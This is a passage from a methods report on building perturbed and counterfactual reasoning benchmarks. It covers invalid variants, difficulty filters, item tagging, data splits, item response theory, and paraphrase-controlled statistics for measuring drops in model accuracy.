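The last term has nothing to do with reasoning. If 6.67% of variants are invalid, a model that scores 95% on both the originals and the valid variants would appear to lose 6.3 points. At 3.33%, it would appear to lose 3.2 points, about a third of the ten-point drop that Xu and colleagues found when they replaced numbers. They correct for this by adding the percentage of invalid items to each model's score, as if the model would have answered all of those items correctly. The larger drops on appended changes remain after that correction.

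Errors can also come from the original benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in GSM8K reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants of one problem. Thatikonda and colleagues corrected six official answers among 224 law-school puzzles. If an edit preserves the answer, a wrong original answer lowers the score on both versions, so it mostly cancels out of the difference between the two scores. It does not cancel out if a model has memorised the wrong answer, because the model gets credit for it on the original.

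### Solvers and experts

How much checking an item needs depends on what the edit changes. In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 turned each competition mathematics problem into a template for the text, a generator of permitted values, and a program that computes the answer. Some variants keep the calculation and change the numbers, names or wording. For others, GPT-5 rewrote the calculation, for instance by replacing a right angle with an arbitrary one.

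Six PhD-level auditors then solved the items without seeing the programs. They accepted all 209 variants that kept the same calculation, so the error rate for new variants of this kind is below about 1.4% with 95% confidence. Of the 2,299 items with a changed calculation, they accepted only 75.4% at first and 95.1% after repairs. This is probably because a program for the same calculation has to reproduce the known answer when given the original numbers, while a program for a new calculation has no known answer to match. Changing 20 minutes to 25 keeps the same calculation, while halving the length of appointments after the break is closer to a new one.

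The auditors found programs that mishandled boundary cases, wording with two readings, and values that made a problem trivial. These faults had little effect on the average score on variants of AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems. Although 36% of the items failed the first audit, 16 models, most of them from 2025, averaged 43.0% on the full set and 44.6% after the auditors repaired or removed the faulty items. A model can still answer a faulty item correctly if it picks the intended reading of an ambiguous sentence or if the problem is trivial. So $e\,a_1$ is a worst case, and a high rate of invalid items doesn't necessarily inflate the drop by much.

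Experts can rewrite items that no program can, as they did for the contrast sets of 2020. An expert can change the order of events in a newspaper story and see straight away whether the question still makes sense. But experts are slow. MATH-Perturb, a set of rewritten competition problems, has 279 pairs, whereas Cheng and colleagues turned all 1,319 GSM8K test problems into programs for about $100. Writing by hand doesn't guarantee sound items either, since people wrote the GSM-Symbolic templates behind the cod example. The best method is probably to get the answer from a program and have someone who hasn't seen that answer solve the finished text.

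Some builders replace that person with a language model. Cheng and colleagues showed a model the program's answer mixed in with slightly wrong ones, and kept an item only if the model could mostly tell them apart. In one set of runs, this check rejected 44% of the candidates that had passed the earlier checks. Some of the rejected candidates must have been sound but too hard for the judge, so the remaining set is easier.

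### New facts, same calculation

Singh and colleagues don't need to derive new answers because their edits leave the original answer unchanged. Their method, which appeared in May 2026, changes the people, objects and relationships in a word problem but keeps the numbers and the calculation. In the example they give their models, Susan bakes 100 cookies for six nephews and her husband takes four. In the edited version, Mala bakes 100 cupcakes for six cousins and finds that four cupcakes are spoiled, so each relative still gets 16.

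The variants came from 100 GSM8K problems. For some, a language model received only the worked solution and had to write a question to fit it. For others, it received the question and had to change the core facts without changing the numbers. Automatic checks then removed variants with the wrong numbers, variants for which GPT-4o flagged the old answer as wrong, and variants that shared too many words with the original or with each other. At least two people reviewed each remaining variant. These reviewers rejected 3.9%, which left 685 of 1,000 attempts.

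One of the rejected items shows why that review is worthwhile. In the original, a peach drink is four-sixths water, and the answer is 14 litres. In the variant, the drink is 60% water, which makes the correct answer 13.4 litres, but the stored answer was still 14. Llama 4 Maverick answered 14, and its working used the old fraction of two-thirds, which appears nowhere in the variant. Without the review, that wrong answer would have been marked correct.

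Singh and colleagues applied the same procedure to problems from GSM-Symbolic and from GSM-Plus, another set of GSM8K variants, with changes such as new numbers, rewording and distracting sentences. They tested 14 model settings, all from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the points lost relative to the original GSM8K problems, with the "SEM" sets at the medium setting of a filter described below:

| Test set | Average of 14 | GPT-5, medium effort | GPT-5.1, medium effort |
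|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K-SEM | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic-SEM | 8.3 | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.4 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| GSM-Plus-SEM | 13.5 | 9.1 | 18.4 |

None of the 14 settings did significantly worse on the paraphrases, and all 14 did significantly worse on each of the three SEM sets.

The method is supposed to make models "recompute solutions under new conditions", but it seems to leave the arithmetic unchanged. For example, a clinic item might become one about a mechanic who inspects six cars at 20 minutes each, rests for half an hour, inspects three more and hopes to catch a ferry at 12:40. The break still runs from 11:00 to 11:30 and the mechanic still finishes at 12:30. None of the edited facts affects the calculation, so a model that had memorised the clinic answer would be right. The model does have to work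 out again, from the new story, which calculation applies. That is reasonable to test, but the change is closer to a very free paraphrase than to a premise edit.

Edits can also change the calculation. Singh and colleagues found that some of the variants most models failed had an added step. In one family, a shopper with $1,100 has $11 left after spending the rest, while in a harder version she has 1% of her money left. They acknowledge that they had no mechanical test of whether two problems require the same calculation.

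They also tried the method on other benchmarks, with two models. Scores fell by about five points on the older BIG-Bench Hard, hardly changed on average on LogicBench and rose on a recent set. They attribute this pattern to memorisation of the older questions. But the BIG-Bench Hard variant they print as an example is faulty. A restaurant has a happy hour from 2pm to 5pm and serves dinner from 5pm to 10pm, and the model must choose the period that covers both. The official answer is 2pm to 8pm, carried over from a question about a soccer field that closed at 8. The right answer, 2pm to 10pm, isn't among the options. If other variants have the same fault, it could account for some of the five-point drop.

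### The strictness filter

The size of the drop on the three main sets depends heavily on the last automatic step. Singh and colleagues gave each variant to three older models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. If any of the three got it wrong, the variant stayed in. If all three solved it, it stayed only if its word overlap with the original fell within a certain range (0.40 to 0.60 at the medium setting). At the strictest setting, every variant that all three had solved was out. Average drops in points, with the number of items in brackets:

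| Filter | GSM8K-SEM | GSM-Symbolic-SEM | GSM-Plus-SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 (685) | 4.0 (2,525) | 5.0 (1,436) |
| Lightest | 2.8 (498) | 5.3 (1,866) | 8.3 (981) |
| Medium | 4.0 (300) | 8.3 (1,150) | 13.5 (637) |
| Strictest | 12.0 (111) | 26.2 (391) | 27.7 (279) |

The headline figure of about 28% comes from the strictest setting, and the unfiltered losses are much smaller. Without the filter, GSM-Plus-SEM is no harder than plain GSM-Plus, where models lost 5.4 points. On GSM8K-SEM, the average loss is about one point more than on paraphrases, and GPT-5 at medium effort loses 1.4 points, which isn't statistically significant. Only GSM-Symbolic seems to show a somewhat larger effect, of 4.0 points against 2.4.

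By a rough calculation, nearly the whole effect is in the variants that at least one of the three older models had failed. If every item counted equally, the 574 GSM8K variants that the strictest setting removes would have an average drop of only 0.4 points, and the items removed from the other two sets would show no drop. These figures are approximate because Singh and colleagues average within each original problem first.

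The failures are still real, since items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, and the filter finds them. But the paraphrases didn't go through the filter. If a builder took 1,000 ordinary paraphrases and kept only those that GPT-4o or one of the others had failed, the remaining ones would look hard too. The comparison is fair only if the edited items and the paraphrases go through the same filter, or if neither set is filtered.

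### Keeping what models get wrong

Keeping only the items that a model fails also selects for faulty ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 edited items have wrong reference answers, and that a model solves 95% of the sound items. It will fail about 48 sound items and, in the worst case, all 50 faulty ones, so about half of the items kept as "hard" will have wrong reference answers.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on 50,000 photographs that people had relabelled. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, and for 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in the main test got wrong. Each time the number of surviving images halved, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of roughly 1.4. Photographs differ from reasoning items, but other benchmarks have produced similar figures. In *MMGist* (2026), 12 models attempted 23,250 questions about images, and 27.8% of the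 695 that none of them solved were defective. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that benchmark faults accounted for 63% of the error cases that experts audited across six physics tests.

The human review in GSM-SEM should have removed most such items. But if the reviewers missed seven, about 1% of the 685 GSM8K variants, most of them would probably pass the strictest filter and make up about 6% of the 111 items left.

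Choosing hard items without running the tested models doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5 judge which of up to five candidates looked hardest, and kept that one. On all three benchmarks where they did this, the chosen items failed the first audit more often than items from a separate pool that skipped this step, perhaps because a muddled premise can make an item look difficult. On AMO-Bench, 46% of the chosen items failed, compared with 36% of the others.

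A third effect works in the opposite direction. The original AMO-Bench problems were chosen partly because strong models had failed them, and some of those failures were bad luck. When Cheng and colleagues made the problems harder, average accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. They also give other reasons for the rise, including that their method can only use answers that a program can compute. But builders who select originals that models failed and then edit them should expect the variants to look easier than they are, whereas selecting the variants themselves by failure makes them look harder.

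## How should the items be tagged and divided into groups?

A program that edits items can also store *tags* describing each edit. Researchers can then use the tags to select groups of edits, such as those that change the answer or those with a load of 4, and compare a model's scores across these groups.

### The record for one variant

Here is a full record for the clinic item with 25-minute appointments:

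| Tag | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Family | clinic-001 | builder's numbering |
| Question | Does she catch the bus? | item text |
| Edit type | number replaced | editing program |
| Edited premise | length of an appointment, 20 → 25 minutes | editing program |
| Recomputation load | 4 | dependency graph |
| Answer changed | yes ("yes" → "no") | solution program, run twice |
| Solution steps | 4 before, 4 after | dependency graph |
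| Size of numbers | largest product 120 before, 150 after | solution program |
| Words changed | 1 of 46 (2%) | text comparison |
| Conflict with common knowledge | none | human judgement |
| Format | silent replacement | editing program |

The family number is needed to compute a paired drop. Each record must also include the question, because the same edit can change the answer to one question but not another. The 18-minute edit, for example, changes when the doctor finishes but not whether she catches the bus.

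Most of the other tags help to rule out rival explanations of a low score. The edit type is useful because a model that relies on a remembered method can handle a new number but fails on a new rule. The old and new values of the premise let a scorer work out which wrong answers are stale or half-updated. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical image models, keeps a similar record of each edit to a written explanation, listing the kind of detail changed, the old and new values, the number of changes (which must be one) and the answer that the edited text implies. The implied answer lets the researchers check that a model changed its answer to the right value, which is a stricter test than checking that it changed at all.

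Each item needs a step count for before the edit and another for after it, because an edit can make the solution shorter. Xu and colleagues count one extra step for every appended change, but their program can overwrite any value in the solution, including one the text never states. If the clinic item ended with "Suppose the break ended at 12:00 instead", the solver could skip the first two steps and work out only the finishing time and the bus.

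A program can fill in every row except the conflict with common knowledge, because a person has to decide that a 50-minute hour is strange and a 25-minute appointment isn't. It can compute load and step count once the builder has fixed a rule for dividing solutions into steps, such as counting derived values (four in the clinic program) or arithmetic and comparison operations (nine).

Cheng and colleagues store a version number and a sampling index as well, so that anyone can regenerate an item exactly. They also flag items for which their pipeline found no valid variant and restated the original problem. This happened for 11 of 100 problems in Beyond-AIME, a set of hard competition problems. Without the flag, those 11 would be counted as variants and hide part of any drop in accuracy.

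### Five groups

The tags sort the items into five groups, shown here for the bus question:

| Group | Clinic example | Catches the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | Each appointment lasts 20 minutes. | yes |
| Paraphrase controls | Each appointment takes 20 minutes. | yes |
| Irrelevant additions | The waiting room has 14 chairs. | yes |
| Answer-preserving premise edits | Each appointment lasts 18 minutes. | yes |
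| Answer-changing premise edits | Each appointment lasts 25 minutes. | no |

Each pair of groups permits a different comparison:

| Groups compared | What a difference in accuracy reflects |
|---|---|
| Originals and paraphrases | new wording |
| Originals and irrelevant additions | extra text and the temptation to use it |
| Originals and answer-preserving edits | a changed fact, where the old answer still scores |
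| Originals and answer-changing edits | everything the edit does, including making the old answer wrong |
| Paraphrases and irrelevant additions | extra content, beyond new wording |
| Paraphrases and answer-preserving edits | changed facts, beyond new wording |
| Paraphrases and answer-changing edits | changed facts and a changed answer, beyond new wording |
| Irrelevant additions and answer-preserving edits | whether a fact matters more when the solution uses it |
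| Irrelevant additions and answer-changing edits | the same, plus the cost of stale answers |
| Answer-preserving and answer-changing edits | the cost of stale answers, if the other tags match |

The last comparison is especially useful when the builder has selected the originals. *Vis2State* (2026) tests programs that solve visual puzzles from a stored description of the picture. The researchers took 200 puzzles that the programs had already solved from each of two collections and edited the descriptions. On the first collection, the programs solved 100% of the answer-preserving versions and 98.0% of the answer-changing ones. On the second, the figures were 98.5% and 93.5%. Accuracy on the originals was 100% by construction, so any error on the edited versions counts as a drop. The five-point gap between the two kinds of edit on the second collection doesn't have this problem, because both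 kinds started from the same solved puzzles.

A group average can also stay level while many individual answers change. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making small edits that preserve meaning, includes an edit that swaps easily confused words. This edit hardly moved any model's net accuracy, yet it changed around fifty answers on each, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Researchers therefore need to keep every item's result along with its family number.

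### What a single "counterfactual" tag hides

If a builder tagged every premise edit "counterfactual", the tag could cover three different edits in the clinic family: changing the bus's departure time to 12:50, writing 25-minute appointments into the text, and appending the same 25 minutes as a supposition. The bus edit has a load of 1, and a model that ignores it still gets the answer right. The other two have a load of 4 and change the answer, but only the appended version keeps the old appointment length in the text.

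An average over edited items depends heavily on the share of edits that change the answer. A model that overlooks one edit in ten and otherwise makes no mistakes scores 98% on a set where 20 of every 100 edits change the answer, and 92% on a set where 80 do. Its paired drop is therefore two points on the first set and eight on the second, and the difference comes entirely from the mix of items.

Even finer labels can combine two changes. Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of edited school mathematics questions, one that replaces all the numbers and one that appends a new value to overwrite a single number. The two groups therefore differ in the number of edited premises as well as in format, which the "edited premise" tag would have made obvious. Dhanda's tuples record the type of edit but not load.

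### Rules for splitting

If anyone trains a model on some of the items and tests it on the rest, every member of a family has to go in the same set. Otherwise the model could learn the clinic solution from the 20-minute version and be tested on the 25-minute one. *EquivSVA* (2026), a dataset of hardware designs with four equivalent versions per family, follows this rule. The rule should also cover worked examples in a prompt. Xu and colleagues found that most models did much better on edited questions when the prompt contained other questions paired with their edited versions.

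Keeping each family on one side of the split doesn't always prevent leakage between training and test data. In the first version of *KinyaMed* (2026), a text dataset, no family or complete text appeared in both training and evaluation, but all 114,321 evaluation rows contained a phrase that also occurred in training and determined the label. The equivalent in a reasoning benchmark would be training on a family about a clinic and testing on a family about a mechanic with the same timetable. The remedy in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a benchmark about company ownership, is to merge any families that share a company or a name, then assign each merged group as a whole. A reasoning benchmark could merge families that share a calculation.

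Sometimes a researcher wants the same families in the training and test sets. Cheng and colleagues point out that new draws from a family used in training test whether a model can apply a known calculation to new values, while unseen families test whether it can do new calculations. Either test is fine if the researcher says which one they used.

Each group should include both "yes" and "no" answers. In the clinic table, the first four groups have the answer "yes" and the last, the answer-changing edits, has "no". A model that tends to say "yes" would therefore appear to have trouble with answer-changing edits. The builder can correct this by adding families whose original answer is "no". If the original bus leaves at 12:20, for instance, changing the appointments to 18 minutes changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

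Every group should contain the same families, but some items don't allow every kind of edit. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, only 405 of 500 items had a valid edit that changed the answer by rewriting a single sentence. If the other 95 stayed among the originals, the original and edited groups would contain different problems. Thatikonda and colleagues handled missing edits by reusing the model's answer to the original item. This keeps the number of questions constant but pulls the measured effect towards zero.

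The versions being compared should contain similar amounts of new text. The full paraphrase of the clinic item from the start of this report has about a 42% word overlap with the original, and the 25-minute edit has 94%, measured as the number of distinct words in both texts divided by the number in either. If heavy rewording lowers a model's accuracy, subtracting that loss from the drop on a one-word edit would make the edit look too easy. The builder can use a lighter paraphrase, such as replacing "lasts" with "takes", or write 25 minutes into the full paraphrase and compare the two reworded versions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) handled a similar problem cautiously in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* by comparing each edit that damaged a text's coherence with the most heavily reworded harmless version.

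Similar edit sizes don't guarantee similar difficulty. Cheng and colleagues measured edit size by averaging the relative change in the numbers and the share of words changed. Their variants of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had edit sizes of 0.28 and 0.30. Yet 16 models, most of them from 2025, lost an average of 14.2 points on the 2024 variants and 7.1 on the 2025 ones.

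*The builder should finalize the tags before running any model.* A builder who has seen the responses can easily find reasons to call a failed item ambiguous or to revise its load. If a tag turns out to be wrong, the builder should correct it under a new version number and recompute the results for every model.

### Difficulty estimated from responses

The tags describe an item's *structural difficulty*, which the builder knows before any model has answered. *Empirical difficulty* comes from the answers. A simple failure rate depends on which models took the test. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, addresses this by estimating the difficulty of every item and the ability of every test taker together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a test taker with ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty $d$ with probability

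$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}.$$

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds by $e$, or about 2.7.

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this model to train a system that rewrites mathematics problems to make them harder for language models. They treated 35 language models as students and had them answer 2,000 difficult problems. The lowest ability estimate was −3.43, for Mistral-7B, which solved 13% of the problems, and the highest was 2.81, for QwQ-32B, which solved 95%. Because 35 is a small sample, they added 400 artificial students whose answers imitated the patterns in the language models' answers.

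The formula shows what one extra unit of difficulty would do to three of these models:

| Model | Ability | Accuracy at $d = 0$ | Accuracy at $d = 1$ | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 2.81 | 94% | 86% | 8 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | −0.14 | 47% | 24% | 22 | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | −3.43 | 3.1% | 1.2% | 2 | 62% |

The items become harder by the same amount for all three models, but the second-strongest model loses the most points and the weakest loses the largest share of its accuracy. A larger drop therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is more sensitive to edits.

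### How RIDE rewrites problems

Li and colleagues trained a small neural network, the *ranker*, to estimate the probability that the first of two problems is harder than the second. This let them estimate the difficulty of a rewritten problem without giving it to all 35 models. The ranker's ranking score was about 72, where guessing gets 50 and a perfect ranker gets 100.

They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to do the rewriting. It first learned from 2,000 rewrites by GPT-5-mini, and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for each attempt. For a problem $q$ and its rewrite $q'$, the reward was

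$$R = 0.5\,[\,p(q', q) - p(q, q')\,] + 0.5\,R_{\text{cor}},$$

where $p(q', q)$ is the ranker's probability that the rewrite is harder. $R_{\text{cor}}$ is 1 if GPT-5-mini judges the rewrite correct and −1 otherwise.

The training had a modest effect. By the ranker's own estimate, the average probability that a rewrite was harder than its original rose from 74.6% for the untrained Qwen3-8B to 80.2% for the trained model. GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of the trained model's rewrites correct, up from 40% before training. The final test sets therefore relied on GPT-5 to filter out faulty problems and on people to check the answers. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so the filter may favour problems that GPT-5 can solve.

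The sets contain rewritten versions of 30 AIME problems and 40 from the AMC, an easier competition. The abstract reports an average drop of 21.73%, relative to each model's original accuracy, across 26 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The results table lists only 23 models, and their average relative drop is about 24%. Their average accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on each set, from 48% to 39% on AIME and from 75% to 66% on AMC.

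Relative drops look large when a model started with few correct answers. GPT-3.5 went from three correct AIME answers to one, a drop of 67%, while Claude Opus 4.1 went from 16 to 11, a drop of 31%. GPT-5 lost two correct answers on AIME and none on AMC, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost none on either. Li and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more robust, but the Rasch model predicts smaller relative drops for stronger models anyway.

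The rewrites are also hard to place in the five groups because over 60% combine at least two kinds of change. One original problem is to find how many times you must pick ten marbles from a bag of 100, with replacement, to have a 95% chance of seeing every marble. In the rewrite, the target rises to 99%, the ten marbles go back together after each draw, and the problem specifies an approximation method. If a model fails the rewrite, any of those changes could be the cause.

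Li and colleagues argue that the drops reflect fragility rather than deeper problems, because accuracy also fell when a rewrite changed only the "surface". It fell by 11 points on easy problems, 13 on medium ones and 19 on hard ones. But their surface category includes new wording, distracting information and new numbers, which belong to three or four of the groups above, since a new number may or may not change the answer. The experiment suggests that such changes can lower scores without adding steps, but it can't show which of them did.

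### What each kind of difficulty is good for

Empirical difficulty measures how hard an item is for a particular set of models, but it doesn't show why. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of GSM8K problems from the answers of 5,000 models and had another model propose explanations. Problems in which intermediate results feed later calculations were about 1.5 units harder than the rest. Problems with a faulty reference answer were about 3.7 units harder, so a high estimate could reflect either a demanding problem or a wrong reference answer.

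A more complex version of item response theory can help identify broken items. It adds a *discrimination* value for each item, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a low value means even some able models failed the item, as they would if its answer key were wrong. The Rasch model that Li and colleagues used has no such value.

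Structural difficulty has the opposite weakness. The builder knows exactly how the 25-minute edit differs from the 12:50 bus, but not whether a load of 4 is any harder for a model than a load of 1. To find out, a researcher can combine the two kinds of difficulty in a *linear logistic test model*, which dates from 1973 and treats an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its features:

$$d_j = c + w_1 \times \text{load}_j + w_2 \times \text{answer changed}_j + \dots$$

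The responses determine the weights. If $w_1$ were 0.5, three extra dependent conclusions would add 1.5 units of difficulty, with the other tags unchanged.

The weights, like the difficulties, depend on which models supplied the answers. If every model in a new panel solved all the clinic variants, their answers would not show that one edit was harder than another, though the loads would still be 1 and 4. A benchmark should therefore list empirical difficulty separately from the tags, with a date and the names of the models used to estimate it.

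## How can the effect of recomputing be separated from the effect of wording?

Once the items are tagged, a researcher can compare a model's accuracy across groups. Suppose the model solves 90% of the originals and 78% of the edited versions. Failure to recompute may not explain the whole 12-point drop, because changing a fact also changes the text, and models sometimes change their answers when only the text changes. Some give different answers even to an identical prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows a distinction from psychological testing to separate these two kinds of variation. *Sampling stability* is how consistently a model responds to the same prompt on separate runs, and *perturbation stability* is how consistently it responds when irrelevant details of the prompt change.

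Irrelevant text affects models differently. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost only 2.1 points on average, but about 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, after a correction for chance. It improved on some other questions. Different models did worse on different questions, and the average correlation between models was 0.00. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of wording separately for each model they test.

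### Subtracting the wording effect

The *paired drop* is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on their variants, within the same families. The *excess drop* is the paired drop on edited items minus the paired drop on paraphrase controls.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 400 families, each family has an original item, one paraphrase and one edited version. A model solves 90% of the originals, 87% of the paraphrases and 78% of the edited items. The paired drop is 12 points for the edits and 3 for the paraphrases, so wording accounts for 3 of the 12 points, leaving an excess drop of 9 points.

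If $a_O$, $a_P$ and $a_E$ stand for the three accuracies, the calculation is

$$(a_O - a_E) - (a_O - a_P) = a_P - a_E.$$

As long as all three groups contain the same families, the scores on the originals cancel out, and the excess drop is the gap in scores between paraphrases and edited items. The originals are still needed to tell whether the model is sensitive to wording.

### How certain are the nine points?

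With 400 families, some of the gap could be luck. To find out how much, the researcher needs the results family by family:

| | Edited item right | Edited item wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase right | 296 | 52 | 348 |
| Paraphrase wrong | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

Give each family a difference $d$ of 1 if the model is right only on the paraphrase, −1 if it is right only on the edit, and 0 otherwise. The mean difference is (52 − 16)/400, or 0.09. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for two models that answer the same questions, and the formula works just as well for one model that answers two versions:

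$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.162}{400}} \approx 0.020.$$

The standard error is about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 5 to 13 points.

If the researcher had only the two percentages and treated them as independent, the standard error would be 2.7 points and the interval about 4 to 14 points. Bringing the standard error back to 2 points would take roughly 75% more families. Pairing helps because a hard problem tends to be hard in both versions, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty.

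The McNemar test checks only whether a split as uneven as 52 to 16 could plausibly arise if neither version were harder. Here the probability is about 1 in 100,000. With few disagreements, the result can depend on which form of the test is used. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend the "mid-p" or the ordinary large-sample form over the exact one, which is too cautious. For a split of 9 to 2, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.065 and the mid-p test 0.039, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

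Many benchmarks have several variants per family. Ten edits of the clinic item aren't ten independent observations, because a model that can't handle the break will probably get most of them wrong. Miller recommends a *clustered* standard error, which allows for this correlation. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per paragraph, the clustered error for a model's score was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an equivalent precaution for paraphrases, resampling each question together with all its paraphrases when estimating uncertainty.

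Benchmark designers should also calculate in advance how small an effect they can detect. If paraphrase and edit disagree in 17% of families, as they do here, 400 families give an 80% chance of detecting an excess drop of just under six points. Detecting a three-point excess with the same probability would take nearly 1,500 families. Averaging several runs of each item also helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, four runs per question halve the variance of a model's score, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

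### Do the two effects add up?

Attributing 3 points to wording and 9 to recomputation assumes that the two effects add up, which they might not. New wording could distract a model enough that it also misses the changed number, making the combined drop larger than the sum of the separate drops. The combined drop could also be smaller than that sum if the same fragile items fail under either kind of change.

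The builder can test this with a fourth version that has both the new wording and the new fact. In the invented benchmark, if the two effects simply add, the score on that version should be 75%, which is 90 minus 3 for the wording and 12 for the edit. (The 12 points include any drop caused by the edit's own change to the text.) A score of 68% would mean that the two changes together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The researcher should then report the effect of the edit separately for each wording, as 12 points in the original and 19 in the paraphrase.

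Adding the effects of wording and recomputing also depends on the scale. The odds of a correct answer are 87 to 13 on the paraphrases and 78 to 22 on the edited items, a reduction of 47%. Applied to the 90% on the originals, the same reduction would give 82.7%, a loss of 7.3 points rather than the 9 found by subtraction. Both figures are valid and lie well inside the confidence interval, but the last point or two of an excess drop depends on the arbitrary choice of scale.

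### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much a conclusion can depend on the comparison with paraphrases. They examined a common kind of experiment in which researchers change one attribute in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and treat any change in the model's answer as an effect of that attribute.

Their objection comes from the theory of causal inference. A treatment has a well-defined effect only if it doesn't matter how the treatment is delivered, an assumption called *treatment variation irrelevance*. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains, for epidemiology, that if delivery does matter, one person can have several potential outcomes under what looks like the same treatment. Text edits have this problem. "25 minutes", "twenty-five minutes" and "five minutes short of half an hour" all state the same fact,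 but a model may handle one better than another. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a *compound treatment* because it combines the new fact with the particular words that express it.

One way is to write the edit in several ways and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead ask whether the edit changes answers more often than a harmless rewording of the same size. They match the size because larger rewordings changed more answers in their test on medical cases. As the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-5.2 paraphrased rose from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. So for each edited prompt, they measured the share of tokens changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that matched it to within half a percentage point, allowing up to 50 attempts.

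Their first test used 919 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender was medically relevant. They measured the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the model's answer changed, for two DeepSeek-R1 models from 2025:

| Model | Gender swapped | Paraphrased | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | 0.27 |
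| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | 0.04 |

The smaller model changed one diagnosis in seven when the patient's gender changed, but comparison with the paraphrases suggests that nearly all of these changes reflect general sensitivity to wording. The abstract reports only the smaller model. The larger one was steadier overall but reacted slightly more to gender than to rewording, so ranking the two models by raw flip rate gives the wrong order for sensitivity to gender.

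They then returned to MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence models' medical decisions. It contains 100 cases with three yes-or-no questions each, such as whether the patient can manage at home. The edits swap the gender, remove it, add hesitant phrases such as "I think", or add colourful language with exclamations. They ran 120 tests, using two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and five measures of change in output. In only 5 tests did the edit have a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase, and all 5 involved colourful language on the smaller model.

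Because the five measures overlap, it is fairer to count combinations of edit, question and model. Two of the 24 showed an effect. When Yang and colleagues compared the edits only with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, 14 did. Most of those 14 are probably real reactions to the text that have little to do with the attribute, although the two comparisons also used different statistics. Rerunning a prompt therefore cannot replace a paraphrase control.

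The 115 negative results are weaker evidence than they may seem. With 100 cases and a correction for multiple tests, if an edit and its paraphrase disagreed on whether the answer flipped in one case out of ten, the edit's flip rate would have to exceed the paraphrase's by about eight percentage points to be significant. The measures based on answer probabilities are more sensitive, but Yang and colleagues say that a null result means only that an effect is indistinguishable from that of rewording. Paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning also make real effects harder to detect.

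The positive result also has a weakness, because some paraphrases of colourful texts changed too few tokens to be an adequate control. Matching worked for 98% of the gender edits, but for only 22% of edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens. One colourful rewrite of a 58-token case required 222 token changes, and the closest paraphrase made 142. But half of the paraphrases of colourful texts reached at least 97% of the target, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

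The method can detect an effect when there is one. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues swapped genders in short professional biographies and asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender to female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. Few answers flipped, because the models were usually very confident either way. The larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases.

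A control for a premise edit needs to match where the wording changes as well as the share of tokens changed. Changing 20 to 25 alters a number that the solution uses twice, while a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens might alter "lasts", which hardly matters to the solution. A closer control would reword the same spot, replacing "20 minutes" with "twenty minutes" or "a third of an hour".

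### When the answer is supposed to change

In the MedQA test, the correct answer is the same before and after the edit, so any flip is a sign of instability. When an edit does change the correct answer, the model should flip, so a low flip rate is a bad result. A perfect model would flip on every such edit and on no paraphrase, for an excess flip rate of 100 points.

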